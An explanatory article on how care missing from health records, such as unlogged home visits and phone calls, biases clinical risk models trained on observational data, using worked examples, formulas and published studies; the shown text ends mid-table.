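# How unrecorded clinical interventions bias risk models trained on observational records

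## What a risk model learns from records of past care

A clinical risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome, such as death or an emergency hospital stay, from data already on record. Developers build one from the histories of earlier patients. Most of those patients were receiving care, which partly determined their outcomes. Some of that care was never recorded, such as a phone call from a nurse or a home visit from a health worker. Patients who stayed well because of unrecorded care look the same in the data as patients who were never in danger, so a model built on that data may score both groups as low risk.

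### Inputs, labels and scores

A risk model is trained on a table of past cases. Each row holds inputs, which are facts that staff knew at the time of prediction (such as age, blood results, and doses missed last week), and a label, which is 1 if the bad outcome followed and 0 if it didn't. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A new patient has no label yet, so the model uses only the inputs to produce a score between 0 and 1, which staff read as a probability.

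*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) describes CHARP, a model developed in Amsterdam on 199,961 visits to heart clinics. Its inputs include kidney function, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and earlier hospital stays. The label is 1 if the patient died or had an unplanned cardiac admission within two years of the visit, which happened after 16.8% of visits. The care patients receive during those two years, such as check-ups, changes of medicine and phone calls, affects the label but can't be among the inputs, because it hasn't happened yet on the day of the prediction.

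Risk scores matter most where there isn't enough help for everyone. *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (Killian, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies a programme in Mumbai where one health worker may have more than 100 patients and can't visit them all. The usual solution is to rank patients by score, or to pick a cut-off called a decision threshold and help those above it. Under British guidelines, as described in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021), doctors should consider a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) for anyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10% on a calculator called QRISK. Care managers for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, can use predicted emergency visits and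 hospital stays in the same way, and *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* tests that practice against an alternative. CHARP's developers instead want to find patients at very low risk, so that the clinic can see them less often.

### Staff chose whom to help

Health records are observational data. They describe ordinary care, in which staff chose whom to help, whereas a randomised trial assigns care at random. The rule or habit staff used to choose is called the treatment policy. They usually helped the patients who looked worst, so the patients who got help were already different from those who didn't.

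Records of past care can make a good treatment look harmful. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk built on more than 400,000 people. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure pills, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the entry for pills from "yes" to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. She should not stop taking the pills. The predicted risk is higher with them because doctors had prescribed them to people with worse histories, such as an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, which is not an input to the model.

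### One patient, two futures

A hypothetical patient has begun to miss doses of a medicine. Her chance of ending up in hospital is 10% if a health worker visits her next month and 50% if nobody does. The 10% is her treated risk, written p1, and the 50% is her untreated risk, p0. Nobody can observe both outcomes for her, because she will either be visited or not. Estimates of p0 and p1 therefore have to come from groups of similar people.

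Suppose the policy at the time led workers to visit 90 of 100 past patients with the same inputs as hers. The share who get help, π, is then 0.9.

| | Patients | Went into hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visited | 90 | 9 |
| Not visited | 10 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 14 |

The bottom row gives the observed risk, μ, which is the share of similar patients who had the outcome with whatever care they received:

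μ = π × p1 + (1 − π) × p0 = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14

(This assumes that workers chose the 90 without regard to anything else that affects hospital stays. If they picked out the sickest, the two groups would have had different risks to start with, and the sum would need different numbers.)

If nobody logged the visits, the developers can't fill in the first two rows of the table. They have only 14 hospital stays among 100 patients who look alike. A naive model, one trained on the records as they stand, will score this patient at about 14%, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

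### Two questions, one score

The risk is 14% if care goes on as before and 50% if clinicians do nothing, so whether 14% is wrong depends on which risk the reader of the score wants to know.

A hospital manager planning beds should use the 14%. If there are 100 such patients and the visits continue, about 14 will need a bed, and a manager who planned for 50 would leave about 36 beds empty. The forecast holds even though the visits are missing from the record, as long as workers keep making them at the same rate. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the article that discusses PREDICT, suggests care planning and psychological support as uses for models that ignore treatment.

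Now suppose the visiting programme loses staff and stops visiting anyone with a score under 20%. Our patient, at 14%, loses her visits, as does everyone like her. The next month, about 50 of these 100 patients go into hospital. The score correctly forecast their risk with visits, but to decide whose visits to stop, the staff needed p0, the risk without visits.

The two answers are the same if the visits achieve nothing, since p0, p1 and μ are then all equal. CHARP is based on a similar hypothesis, that a substantial share of routine heart-clinic visits makes little difference to outcomes in the short to medium term. That may well be true, but a model that predicts admissions can't establish the effect of visits. Selder and colleagues write that their scores reflect outcomes under current care, not untreated risk, and that close follow-up may itself keep some patients stable. For now, only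 researchers see the scores CHARP produces every morning, and its developers want a prospective study before anyone spaces out appointments.

The two answers differ in *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020), which used records of 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the estimated chance of dying within ten years was about 43% if transplants continued as in recent years, and 59–62%, depending on the method of estimation, if there were no transplants. At 70 the gap was smaller, because fewer people of that age get a transplant. The registries recorded who had a transplant and when, which made it possible to estimate both numbers.

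Developers often leave it unclear which of these risks they have estimated, or recommend the model for the wrong use. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 early models for predicting how Covid-19 patients would fare. Developers recommended 21 of them for decisions about starting treatment, though their analyses didn't support that use. Of those 21 papers, 12 never mentioned treatment. None of the 33 models estimated the risk without treatment.

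### What the accuracy figures measure

Testing mostly doesn't catch the problem, and knowing what the standard tests are helps explain why.

Developers judge a model on a test set, a batch of past records kept out of training, because a model nearly always looks good on its own training data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show how much testing on training data can overstate accuracy. They built models on small samples from a trauma trial and tested each one on its own sample. A standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model built on the full data.

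That measure was the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which describes discrimination, or how well a model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. CHARP's AUC is 0.77. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every score by 100 would not change it.

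Calibration is how closely a model's risk scores match the rate at which the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives a score of 14% to each patient in a large group, about 14 in every 100 of them should have the outcome.

Once a threshold is set, the false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who will have the outcome but also raises more false alarms, so where to set it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour, where a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a patient who has cancer.

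All of these figures compare scores with recorded outcomes, and the test and training outcomes occurred under the same treatment policy, with the same visits missing from the records. For the 100 patients, a model that predicts a 14% risk is perfectly calibrated on the test set, while one that predicts 50%, their correct untreated risk, looks badly calibrated. At a threshold of 20%, the second model also produces 86 false positives, although about 36 of those patients stayed out of hospital only because somebody visited them.

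Testing the model on new patients doesn't help either if staff treat them as before. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) note in *From algorithms to action* that a well-estimated model would pass a prospective test under the historic treatment policy and could still harm patients once doctors used it to change treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can also discriminate well after it is in use and still cause harm. A high AUC is decent evidence about μ but very weak evidence about p0 unless there is some separate reason to think that the care made no difference.

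### A missing treatment is not a missing characteristic

Researchers who work with observational data worry a great deal about unmeasured confounders, which are patient characteristics that affected both treatment and outcome but are missing from the data. The high-blood-pressure diagnosis left out of PREDICT is one example. Prosepe and colleagues met the same problem in Dutch records of 22,251 people hospitalized with Covid-19. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, they estimated a 40% chance of dying within 28 days if intensive care was available as usual, and 39% if he could never go to intensive care. Taken literally, these estimates mean that access to intensive care slightly raised his risk of dying. The researchers attributed this mostly to missing measurements, such as oxygen saturation and breathing rate, that affect both who goes to intensive care and who dies.

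Causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of actions, has standard methods for this kind of problem. To estimate untreated risk, these methods require three conditions, which van Geloven and colleagues set out in the dialysis paper. Exchangeability requires the data to include enough of the characteristics that both drove treatment decisions and affect the outcome. Consistency requires a patient's outcome in the hypothetical world without treatment to match what would happen if that patient actually went untreated. Positivity requires both treated and untreated patients of every relevant kind. An unmeasured confounder breaks exchangeability, which is serious, but the analyst still knows who went to intensive care and who stayed on the ward, and can ask what else differed between them and look for the oxygen readings.

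When home visits are not logged, the data have no treatment column, so researchers cannot compare treated and untreated patients. Killian and colleagues had this problem in Mumbai, where their data did not show which patients had received an intervention, and the standard techniques all require that information. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2024) explains formally that the usual estimator cannot be computed without this information because it includes a term for whether each patient got the treatment. The usual methods for missing data don't apply either, because they need some complete cases for each treatment option, and here there are none.

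Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen add that the effect of a hidden treatment is not identifiable without further assumptions, which means that different effects can fit the same data equally well. You'd get 14 hospital stays among the 100 patients if workers visited 90 of them and cut their risk from 50% to 10%. You'd also get 14 if workers visited half the patients and cut their risk from 20% to 8%, or if the visits did nothing and everyone's risk was 14% all along.

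## How care drops out of the record

Home visits like the ones in that example can be missing from training data for several reasons, some easier to fix than others. Staff may never have written them down. They may have logged them in a system that the developers never saw, or in a free-text note that no program processed. Sometimes the developers had the entries and left them out. The reverse error also occurs, when the record shows a treatment that the patient never took.

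### Care that nobody writes down

Researchers measure how much care goes unrecorded by watching staff at work and then checking what they entered. Vanthienen, Martin and Depaire (2026), in *Investigating the (mis)match between electronic health records and actual nursing work*, followed one nurse per shift on two wards of a Belgian hospital for about 120 hours. The nurses carried out 1,435 interventions and made 393 entries in the electronic record. The ratio of these numbers would exaggerate how much care went unrecorded, because one entry can cover several tasks and the most common interventions included conferring with colleagues and doing the paperwork itself.

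The observer never saw an entry for 24 of the 59 kinds of work, and a nurse who took part said that staff never record 12 of those. One of the 12 is keeping the patient's surroundings safe, which the observer saw nurses do 79 times. If that work prevents falls, the data will not show why these patients did not fall.

An older Italian study, *If it is not recorded, it has not been done!* (De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues, 2010), observed the care of 21 patients who had major abdominal surgery and found only 40% of the nursing activities in the nursing records. The records contained 47% of the technical interventions but only 3% of the educational ones, though teaching patients to look after themselves may well keep them out of hospital later.

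Doctors' notes have similar gaps. In *How Valid Are Medical Records and Patient Questionnaires for Physician Profiling* (Stange, Zyzanski and colleagues, 1998), research nurses observed visits by 4,454 patients to 138 family physicians. The records seldom listed a service that the physician hadn't provided, but they omitted most of the counselling about health habits. They captured examinations, laboratory tests and immunisations moderately well. A 2009 review, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, cites a comparison with audio recordings in which the records included 83% of blood pressure measurements, 31% of advice to stop smoking and 29% of counselling about alcohol.

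Researchers can also check charts by sending trained actors to doctors as patients. *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?* (Luck, Peabody and colleagues, 2000) reported on 160 such visits to 20 doctors at two American veterans' clinics. The doctors didn't know which patients were actors. After each visit, the actor filled in a checklist of what the doctor had done. The charts recorded 70% of the necessary care on those checklists.

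Newer studies suggest that electronic records haven't closed the gap. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 visits at American veterans' clinics that had used electronic records for years. Only 31% of the notes fully covered the medical problems that patients had brought up. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 bedside discussions on surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. Reviewers identified 1,230 points, such as a change of diet, that they thought could harm the patient's progress or delay discharge if nobody wrote them down. The notes left out 28.3% of these and got another 4.1% wrong. Both studies compare notes with conversations, so they don't count treatments directly. But if the note omits a change of diet agreed at the bedside and the ward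 makes the change, the patient has had care that the note doesn't show. The staff also knew they were being filmed, and Treloar and colleagues point out that people probably write worse notes when they aren't.

Telephone calls are closer to the kind of help that kept patients safe in Mumbai, but the figures for them are older. *Documentation of after-hours telephone contacts by family medicine residents* (1989) compared a university operator's logbook with the slips that trainee doctors in South Carolina had filed over ten weeks. The trainees had documented 38% of the calls. Recent counts of this kind are scarce, though calls are still common. In *Inefficient Processes and Associated Factors in Primary Care Nursing* (2024), some nurses reported getting 20 to 50 a day from their call centre and complained that the electronic record couldn't track follow-ups.

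Some help is even more informal. A health worker might ask a patient's daughter to sit with her mother while she takes her pills. That could make a real difference to whether the mother finishes treatment, but there may be no form on which to record it.

### Care logged somewhere else

Doctors at the Finnish Student Health Service had an electronic patient record and a separate, ordinary email system. For one week in May 2003, 52 of them tallied their contacts with patients. *Use of email for patient communication in student health care* (Castrén, Niemi and Virjo, 2005) compared the tally with the record.

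| Type of contact | Doctors' tally | Expected from the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 2,296 | 2,107 |
| Phone calls | 948 | 758 |
| Emails | 449 | 121 |

The difference for visits was small enough to be due to chance, but about a fifth of phone calls and 73% of emails seemed to be missing from the record. The 73% is best read as an upper estimate. The right-hand column is the record's total for all the service's doctors, scaled down to the number who replied, so if doctors who email a lot were more likely to answer a survey about email, the true gap was smaller.

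LSU Law's *Telephone Encounters* recommends that offices with paper records keep a central telephone log, because pulling a patient's chart for every call is too much trouble, but warns that such logs can keep important information out of the chart. Community nurses in Italy have a similar problem with software. In *Perceived barriers and facilitators to family and community nurses' care* (2025), nurses told interviewers that their official system was built for home and palliative care and had no place for much of what they do. One said that the team documented everything in Excel instead, and so couldn't report its work through official channels. A developer who gets an extract from the official system will see very little of that team's work.

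Whether care enters the record can also vary between sites in the same programme. *Evaluation of household assessment data collected by community health workers* covers three sites in Cape Town that shared a database. One of them, Eastridge, used its own referral system, and its referrals never reached the database.

Care recorded only in free text can also be left out of a model's training data. In the veterans' system that Weiner and colleagues studied, each progress note is a single block of prose. If a doctor types in a note that she rang the patient's son, a developer who builds a training table from coded fields will miss the call unless somebody searches the notes. Coded entries can be ambiguous or inconsistent. On the Belgian wards, an entry of vital signs could mean that a nurse had measured them or had only been preparing a handover report, and nurses sometimes filed the same task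 under different headings out of habit.

### Care the developers left out

Prescriptions and operations usually reach the record in coded form, so developers could allow for them. In *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues (2017) checked whether they had, by reviewing 302 articles, published up to June 2013, on models that predict cardiovascular disease in the general population. Of these, 91 (30%) did not mention treatment. The share that did rose from 56% of articles published up to 2008 to 83% of later ones. Coverage was uneven, with medication mentioned in 135 articles, surgery in 39, and programmes to change diet, exercise or smoking in 2.

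The review also covered the timing of treatment, which matters more for risk models than whether an article mentions treatment at all. Of the 124 articles that developed a new model, 54 used treatment as an input and 20 excluded treated patients, nearly always based on what patients were taking at the start of follow-up. Only two articles reported changes in medication during follow-up, and none included those changes in the model.

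Treatment that begins after the prediction and before the outcome is called treatment drop-in, and it can be common. Pajouheshnia and colleagues cite a group of patients in which statin use rose from 9.7% to 63.7% over ten years. A model trained only on who took statins on the first day would count more than half of that group as untreated even though they later started the drug. It would then use their heart attack rate as the rate without statins. Excluding patients who already take the drug doesn't solve this, because it leaves in everyone who starts later.

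Omitting a treatment does not always bias a risk model. Pajouheshnia and colleagues distinguish the treatment that a model is meant to guide from the background care that everyone gets anyway. If doctors will use the score to decide who needs a statin, statins started during follow-up bias it. Aspirin taken as part of routine care biases the score only if the model is used in a clinic where fewer people take aspirin.

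It's hard to tell how many of these developers ignored treatment data and how many didn't have any. Nine articles reported that the data weren't available, and the reviewers suspect the same was true for others, since tracking medication over years is expensive. The reviewers also looked at three later calculators, including QRISK3, the successor to the British calculator used for statin decisions, and none allowed for treatment drop-in.

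### Treatment on record that the patient never had

An entry in the record doesn't prove that something happened. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient encounters. Observation or audio confirmed only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the doctors recorded asking about, and 53.2% of the body systems that they recorded examining. For treatments, the more common problem is probably that the patient doesn't follow through. A prescription shows what a doctor ordered and a pharmacy record shows what somebody collected, but neither shows whether the patient took the medicine.

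Even hospital nurses, who hand over the dose themselves, may record it first. On the Belgian wards, nurses logged 74% of medication administrations before giving the medicine, typically less than a minute ahead. Most of these early entries were presumably accurate in the end, but if a patient refuses the dose, somebody has to correct the record. In the Mumbai tuberculosis data, health workers entered some doses by hand, which raises a related doubt about who saw the patient take them.

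This error distorts the treated risk, p1. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a hospital stay from 50% to 10%, but 20 of the 100 patients prescribed it never take it. About 8 of the 80 who take it will go into hospital, and about 10 of the 20 who don't. The records show about 18 hospital stays among 100 "treated" patients, so the drug looks less effective than it is. Unlogged care distorts the untreated risk, because it puts patients who received care among the untreated.

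False entries and omissions may need different remedies. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, doctors received feedback based on visits by undercover actors. Afterwards, the odds of a false entry fell by about a quarter. The odds that a doctor didn't record something they had done fell by about a tenth, which could easily have been chance.

### Why the gaps are not random

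The evidence suggests that omissions from the record depend on the type of care. Low-effort help that consists mostly of talking goes unlogged far more often than procedures do, as the figures for patient education and smoking advice show. Automatic recording widens this gap. On the Belgian wards, monitors sent vital signs straight to the electronic record, so those entries took no effort, while a nurse who removed a trip hazard had nowhere to record it. If staff instead forgot to log one visit in three, regardless of the visit or patient, a statistician who knew that rate could correct for it fairly easily.

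Doctors also record less of the care they give informally. *General practitioners treating their own family members*, a German survey, found that doctors documented 53% to 66% of the treatments they gave to relatives who weren't registered with them, mostly outside the practice. For spouses and children who were registered patients, they documented more than 80%. Doctors' families are an unusual group, but the same doctors treated both groups of relatives, and registration seems to have made much of the difference.

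The evidence on urgency is thinner. De Marinis and colleagues found that records matched care less well on days when nurses did more, as one would expect if busy nurses drop documentation first. A nursing audit of 403 cases in an Italian emergency department, summarised in *Abstracts of the XXX FADOI Italian Conference* (2025), found that incomplete records were associated with the complexity of the patient's care. But the day and time of a call made no difference to whether the South Carolina trainees documented it, and the Australian ward-round notes were more accurate for older patients.

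Logging also depends on the site and the person writing the record. *Adherence to Evidence‐Based Guidelines and Implications When Designing Electronic Documentation* compares two hospitals' records of urinary catheters. The hospital with an electronic template recorded the insertion date for 54% of patients, compared with 35% at the hospital without one. At the Cape Town site of Nomzamo, 28% of people with a health risk had a referral on record, compared with 2% at Mamre. On the surgical ward rounds, individual junior doctors recorded between 35.5% and 88.9% of the important points, and months of experience didn't explain the variation. A developer who pools records from several sites could easily mistake a difference in paperwork for a difference in care.

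Checks for missing data don't catch this, because they only count blanks in rows that exist. *Evaluating the acceptability, feasibility, and implementation fidelity* (2026) describes an app that South African outreach teams use to trace tuberculosis contacts. Workers had filled in about 95% of the tuberculosis fields for 2,129 households, but that figure can't account for any visit a worker made without opening the app. Blanks in existing rows are also ambiguous. The Cape Town researchers couldn't tell whether workers had asked everyone about symptoms and recorded only the positive answers, or had never asked.

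Developers know that gaps in a model's inputs carry information. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains that clinicians test the patients they are worried about, so a missing blood result often means that the patient seemed well. A common remedy is to add an input that marks the result as missing. This is less useful for missing care, because a missing visit record may mean that the patient didn't need a visit, or that a worker made the visit and was too busy to log it.

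Developers usually code a missing entry in the treatment column as "no treatment". In the earlier example, 90 of 100 patients got a visit, and the risk was 10% with a visit and 50% without one. Suppose workers logged only 40 of the 90 visits.

| | Patients | Went into hospital | Apparent risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit logged | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| No visit logged | 60 | 10 | 17% |

The second row mixes 50 patients who had an unlogged visit with the 10 who had none. The untreated risk appears to be 17% when it is really 50%, and the visits appear to cut risk by 7 percentage points when they cut it by 40. With no log at all, the developer would have known that the comparison was impossible. Here there is a treatment column, and the standard methods will run on it and produce an answer. (The sum assumes that workers logged visits without regard to how ill the patient was. If they skipped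 the log mainly for their sickest patients, or mainly for routine visits, the numbers would be different again.)

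## How missing care makes high-risk patients look low-risk

A partial log misleads developers about how well visits work. With no log at all, the risk score itself goes wrong, and a little algebra gives the size of the error. The observed risk is an average of the untreated and treated risks, weighted by the share of patients who got help:

μ = (1 − π) × p0 + π × p1

Let δ be the amount by which help lowers the risk, so δ = p0 − p1. Putting p0 − δ in place of p1 gives

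μ = p0 − πδ

In the earlier example, a visit lowered the risk by 40 percentage points and 90% of patients got one, so the observed risk was 14%, 36 points below the untreated risk of 50%.

A naive model learns μ, so it underestimates the untreated risk by πδ. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes the same error in risk tools for child-welfare hotlines, where call workers decide which families to investigate. For cases that respond to intervention, a tool trained on past outcomes underestimates the risk they would face without it.

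The error is the share of patients who were helped multiplied by δ, the average reduction in their risk. It is small if the help did little or few patients got it, and large if staff gave effective help to most of a group. The formula still holds when staff chose patients based on something missing from the model's inputs, as long as δ is averaged over the patients they actually helped. The better staff are at picking the patients who will benefit, the further the model's scores therefore fall below the untreated risk.

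### When the ranking reverses

Staff usually give more help to patients they think are in danger, so unrecorded care lowers the risk scores of high-risk patients most. This can change how patients rank by risk, whereas an equal error for everyone would not.

Take two groups, A and B, where A has the higher untreated risk. The naive model ranks A below B when

p0A − πAδA < p0B − πBδB

which rearranges to

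πAδA − πBδB > p0A − p0B

The left-hand side is how much more risk the staff removed from A than from B. The right-hand side is how much riskier A would be than B without their help. If the left-hand side is larger, A looks safer than B.

Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and a home visit cuts any patient's risk of a hospital stay by 75%. Group A might be people who missed several doses of a medicine last week, and group B might be people who missed one.

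| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated risk (p0) | 40% | 20% |
| Risk with a visit (p1) | 10% | 5% |
| Share visited (π) | 80% | 5% |
| Risk removed by visits (πδ) | 24 points | 0.75 points |
| Observed risk (μ) | 16% | 19.25% |

Without visits, a patient in A is twice as likely as a patient in B to go into hospital, a gap of 20 points. Visits lowered the risk in A by 23.25 points more than in B, so the model gives the patient in A the lower score.

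Unrecorded help makes A look safer than B only if it reaches most of A and greatly reduces risk. If workers had visited half of A, its observed risk would have been 25%, still above B's. A's observed risk falls below B's only when they visit more than about 69% of A. A visit must also cut risk by more than half, because A's untreated risk is double B's. If it cut risk by less than half, A would still look riskier even if workers visited everyone in A and nobody in B. I would therefore expect reversals more with intensive, well-targeted help than with a routine reminder.

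A model can still cause harm without reversing the groups' risk ranking. If half of group A is visited and the decision threshold is 30%, the model would put everyone in A at 25% risk, below the threshold, although their untreated risk is 40%.

### What the wrong ranking costs

Workers in the example made 850 visits, 800 of them to group A. Suppose a manager now assigns all 850 visits to the group with the higher score.

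| Who gets the 850 visits | Hospital stays in A | Hospital stays in B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past practice (800 to A, 50 to B) | 160 | 192.5 | 352.5 |
| All to B, following the naive model | 400 | 72.5 | 472.5 |
| All to A, following untreated risk | 145 | 200 | 345 |

These are expected numbers, which is why they include half patients. A visit prevents 0.30 hospital stays in A and 0.15 in B, so each visit moved from A to B adds 0.15 stays. Moving 800 visits adds 120 stays.

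A correct model would have prevented only 7.5 more hospital stays than past practice, because the workers were already visiting mostly the right people. The potential harm from the naive model was much larger than this gain. This will often be true where staff already choose patients well, which is also where the ranking is most likely to reverse.

Visits should go to the patients with the largest δ, who aren't always those with the largest p0. Here they are the same patients, because a visit cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If the patients at highest risk were too ill for a visit to help, workers following even a perfect ranking by untreated risk would go to the wrong homes.

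### Why the test set does not reveal the fault

The test set is missing the same visits as the training data, so about 16% of A and 19.25% of B in the test set go into hospital, as the naive model predicts. The model's ranking therefore looks right when checked against the labels.

A model with the correct untreated risks, 40% and 20%, does badly on the same test. The AUC makes this plain.

| | AUC on the test set | AUC if nobody had been visited |
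| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive model | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correct model of untreated risk | 0.47 | 0.62 |

All four figures are modest because a model that can only tell two groups apart can't discriminate very well. But on the test set the correct model does worse than chance, so a developer who compared the two models would discard it.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives exact conditions under which acting on a model's scores harms a group of patients. These conditions depend on how treatment changes for that group and whether the treatment works, not on the model's accuracy on past data. Good performance, even at an outside hospital, therefore doesn't guarantee that acting on the scores will help patients.

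The naive model would fail at a hospital with different treatment practices. Van Geloven and colleagues explain in their dialysis paper that a model ignoring treatment stays accurate for new patients only if a similar share of each subgroup starts treatment. At a hospital that never visited anyone in A, 40% of those patients would be admitted, but the model would predict 16%. The developers would at least see that something was wrong, though they might attribute the error to a sicker population.

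### Why a correct model seems to overestimate risk

On the original test set, the correct model predicts 600 hospital stays, but only 352.5 happen. Nearly all of the excess is in group A, where the model predicts 400 and the records contain 160. In group B it predicts 200 and the records contain 192.5, so it looks accurate there.

Checking subgroups separately, normally good practice, can therefore lead a developer to blame the model for an effect of treatment. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) built a method that searches for subgroups in which a model performs badly. They warn that a model may seem to overestimate risk in a subgroup that systematically gets an effective treatment, even if it is well calibrated for untreated patients. Their method compares the model's scores with estimated outcomes without treatment,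 but this requires knowing who was treated. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) adds that the usual performance checks fail worst for groups that get treatment more often or benefit more from it, so a fairness check could pass a model that discriminates against one of these groups.

Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, measured the effect by simulation. They generated 1,000 untreated patients, about 20% of whom had the outcome, and built a model with two inputs on them. They then generated another 1,000 patients in the same way, gave some of them a treatment that lowers risk, and tested the model on this second set. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 15 scenarios, which differed in who got the treatment and how well it worked.

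By design, the model correctly predicted untreated risk. The researchers judged it by its AUC and by the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 1 when a model predicts the right number of events and below 1 when it seems to predict too many.

| Treatment in the test data | Observed ÷ expected events | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 25% treated, odds of the outcome cut by 20% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
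| 50% treated at random, odds halved | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 50% treated, mainly those at higher risk, odds halved | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 50% treated, including nearly everyone above 18% risk, odds halved | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 75% treated, mainly those at higher risk, odds cut by 70% | 0.49 | 0.61 |

In the last row, a correct model seems to predict twice as many events as occur. The results follow the formula closely. A weak treatment that few people get causes almost no distortion, and the distortion grows with both π and δ. Treatment given at random lowers the number of events but barely affects the AUC. When the treatment goes to high-risk patients, it brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls too.

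Developers who see a ratio of 0.76 commonly recalibrate by lowering all the scores until the average prediction matches the observed event rate. Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against this when the purpose is to test a model of untreated risk. Recalibrating can also hide real faults in the model, because it corrects for treatment and every other difference between the two sets of patients at once. In the two-group example, a developer who corrected each group separately would end up with the naive model.

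It's hard to tell how often this happens in practice. *Validation of the pooled cohort risk score in an Asian population* tested an American calculator of cardiovascular risk on primary care patients and found fewer events than it predicted. The researchers thought treatment could be the reason. But a calculator can also overestimate risk because it is old. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* found that the same equations, which came from patients recruited between the late 1960s and early 1990s, overestimated risk in American veterans. Re-estimating the weight of each risk factor improved calibration, and adding statin use at the start of the study did not improve discrimination. This is weak evidence against treatment as the main explanation, because statins could have prevented many events without affecting discrimination much, and statin use at the start doesn't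 capture patients who began treatment later.

### When the error does no harm

The harmless cases follow fairly directly from the formula. The first is when care continues unchanged within each group, as in the forecast of hospital beds. The forecast fails if workers make the same 850 visits in total but move some of them from group A to group B.

The error also disappears if the intervention has no effect, because δ is then zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves a related result for a simplified setting (Theorem 11). If a model is well calibrated on past data and doctors then use it to decide on treatment, it stays well calibrated only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment decision did not change or the treatment made no difference. So in this setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after deployment has had no effect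 on outcomes.

Treatments usually have some effect, but it is sometimes too small to matter for the risk score. In *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) studied 710 men in Turin with prostate cancer that had not spread. Surgeons removed the prostate in 302 of them (42.5%) within six months of diagnosis. The researchers built one model of the risk of spread within five years that ignored the surgery, and another for a simulated population in which nobody had it. On that simulated population, the models had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84. Switching models moved 11.6% of the real patients into a different risk band, some up and some down.

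I would put little weight on that small difference. The cancer spread in only 48 men, and the data were compatible with surgery doing anything from reducing the rate of spread by 68% to increasing it by 29%. Men who had surgery were also much less likely to die of other causes, probably because surgeons chose healthier men, and the simulation may have reproduced that bias. Zugna and colleagues expect larger differences for treatments more strongly linked to the outcome.

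In the remaining harmless case, staff use the score only to add help to usual care. Killian and colleagues note that even a naive model could make valid recommendations for actions in addition to what health workers normally do. Suppose the programme can make 100 extra visits, nobody knows who is already getting one, and a second visit to the same patient achieves nothing. In group B, 95 of the extra visits would reach patients who would otherwise have had none, preventing about 14 hospital stays. In group A, only 20 would, preventing 6. The naive model's ranking, which puts B first, is therefore correct for this purpose.

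Prosepe and colleagues suggest a similar use for models that ignore treatment. The models could identify patients whose risk is high under current care, and these patients could be chosen for trials of treatments that aren't yet part of that care. But a high score doesn't show whether more treatment would lower a patient's risk, or by how much, as van Geloven and colleagues point out in their article on risk assessment.

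The new visits must also add to the existing ones. If workers make time for them by dropping a few patients in A, the programme is again reallocating visits by the wrong ranking. Like the existing visits, the new ones will change outcomes, which matters if anyone retrains the model.

### What a record of the visits would change

Most of this difficulty goes away if somebody logs the visits. For the two groups, the developers would have this table.

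| | Patients | Hospital stays | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, visited | 800 | 80 | 10% |
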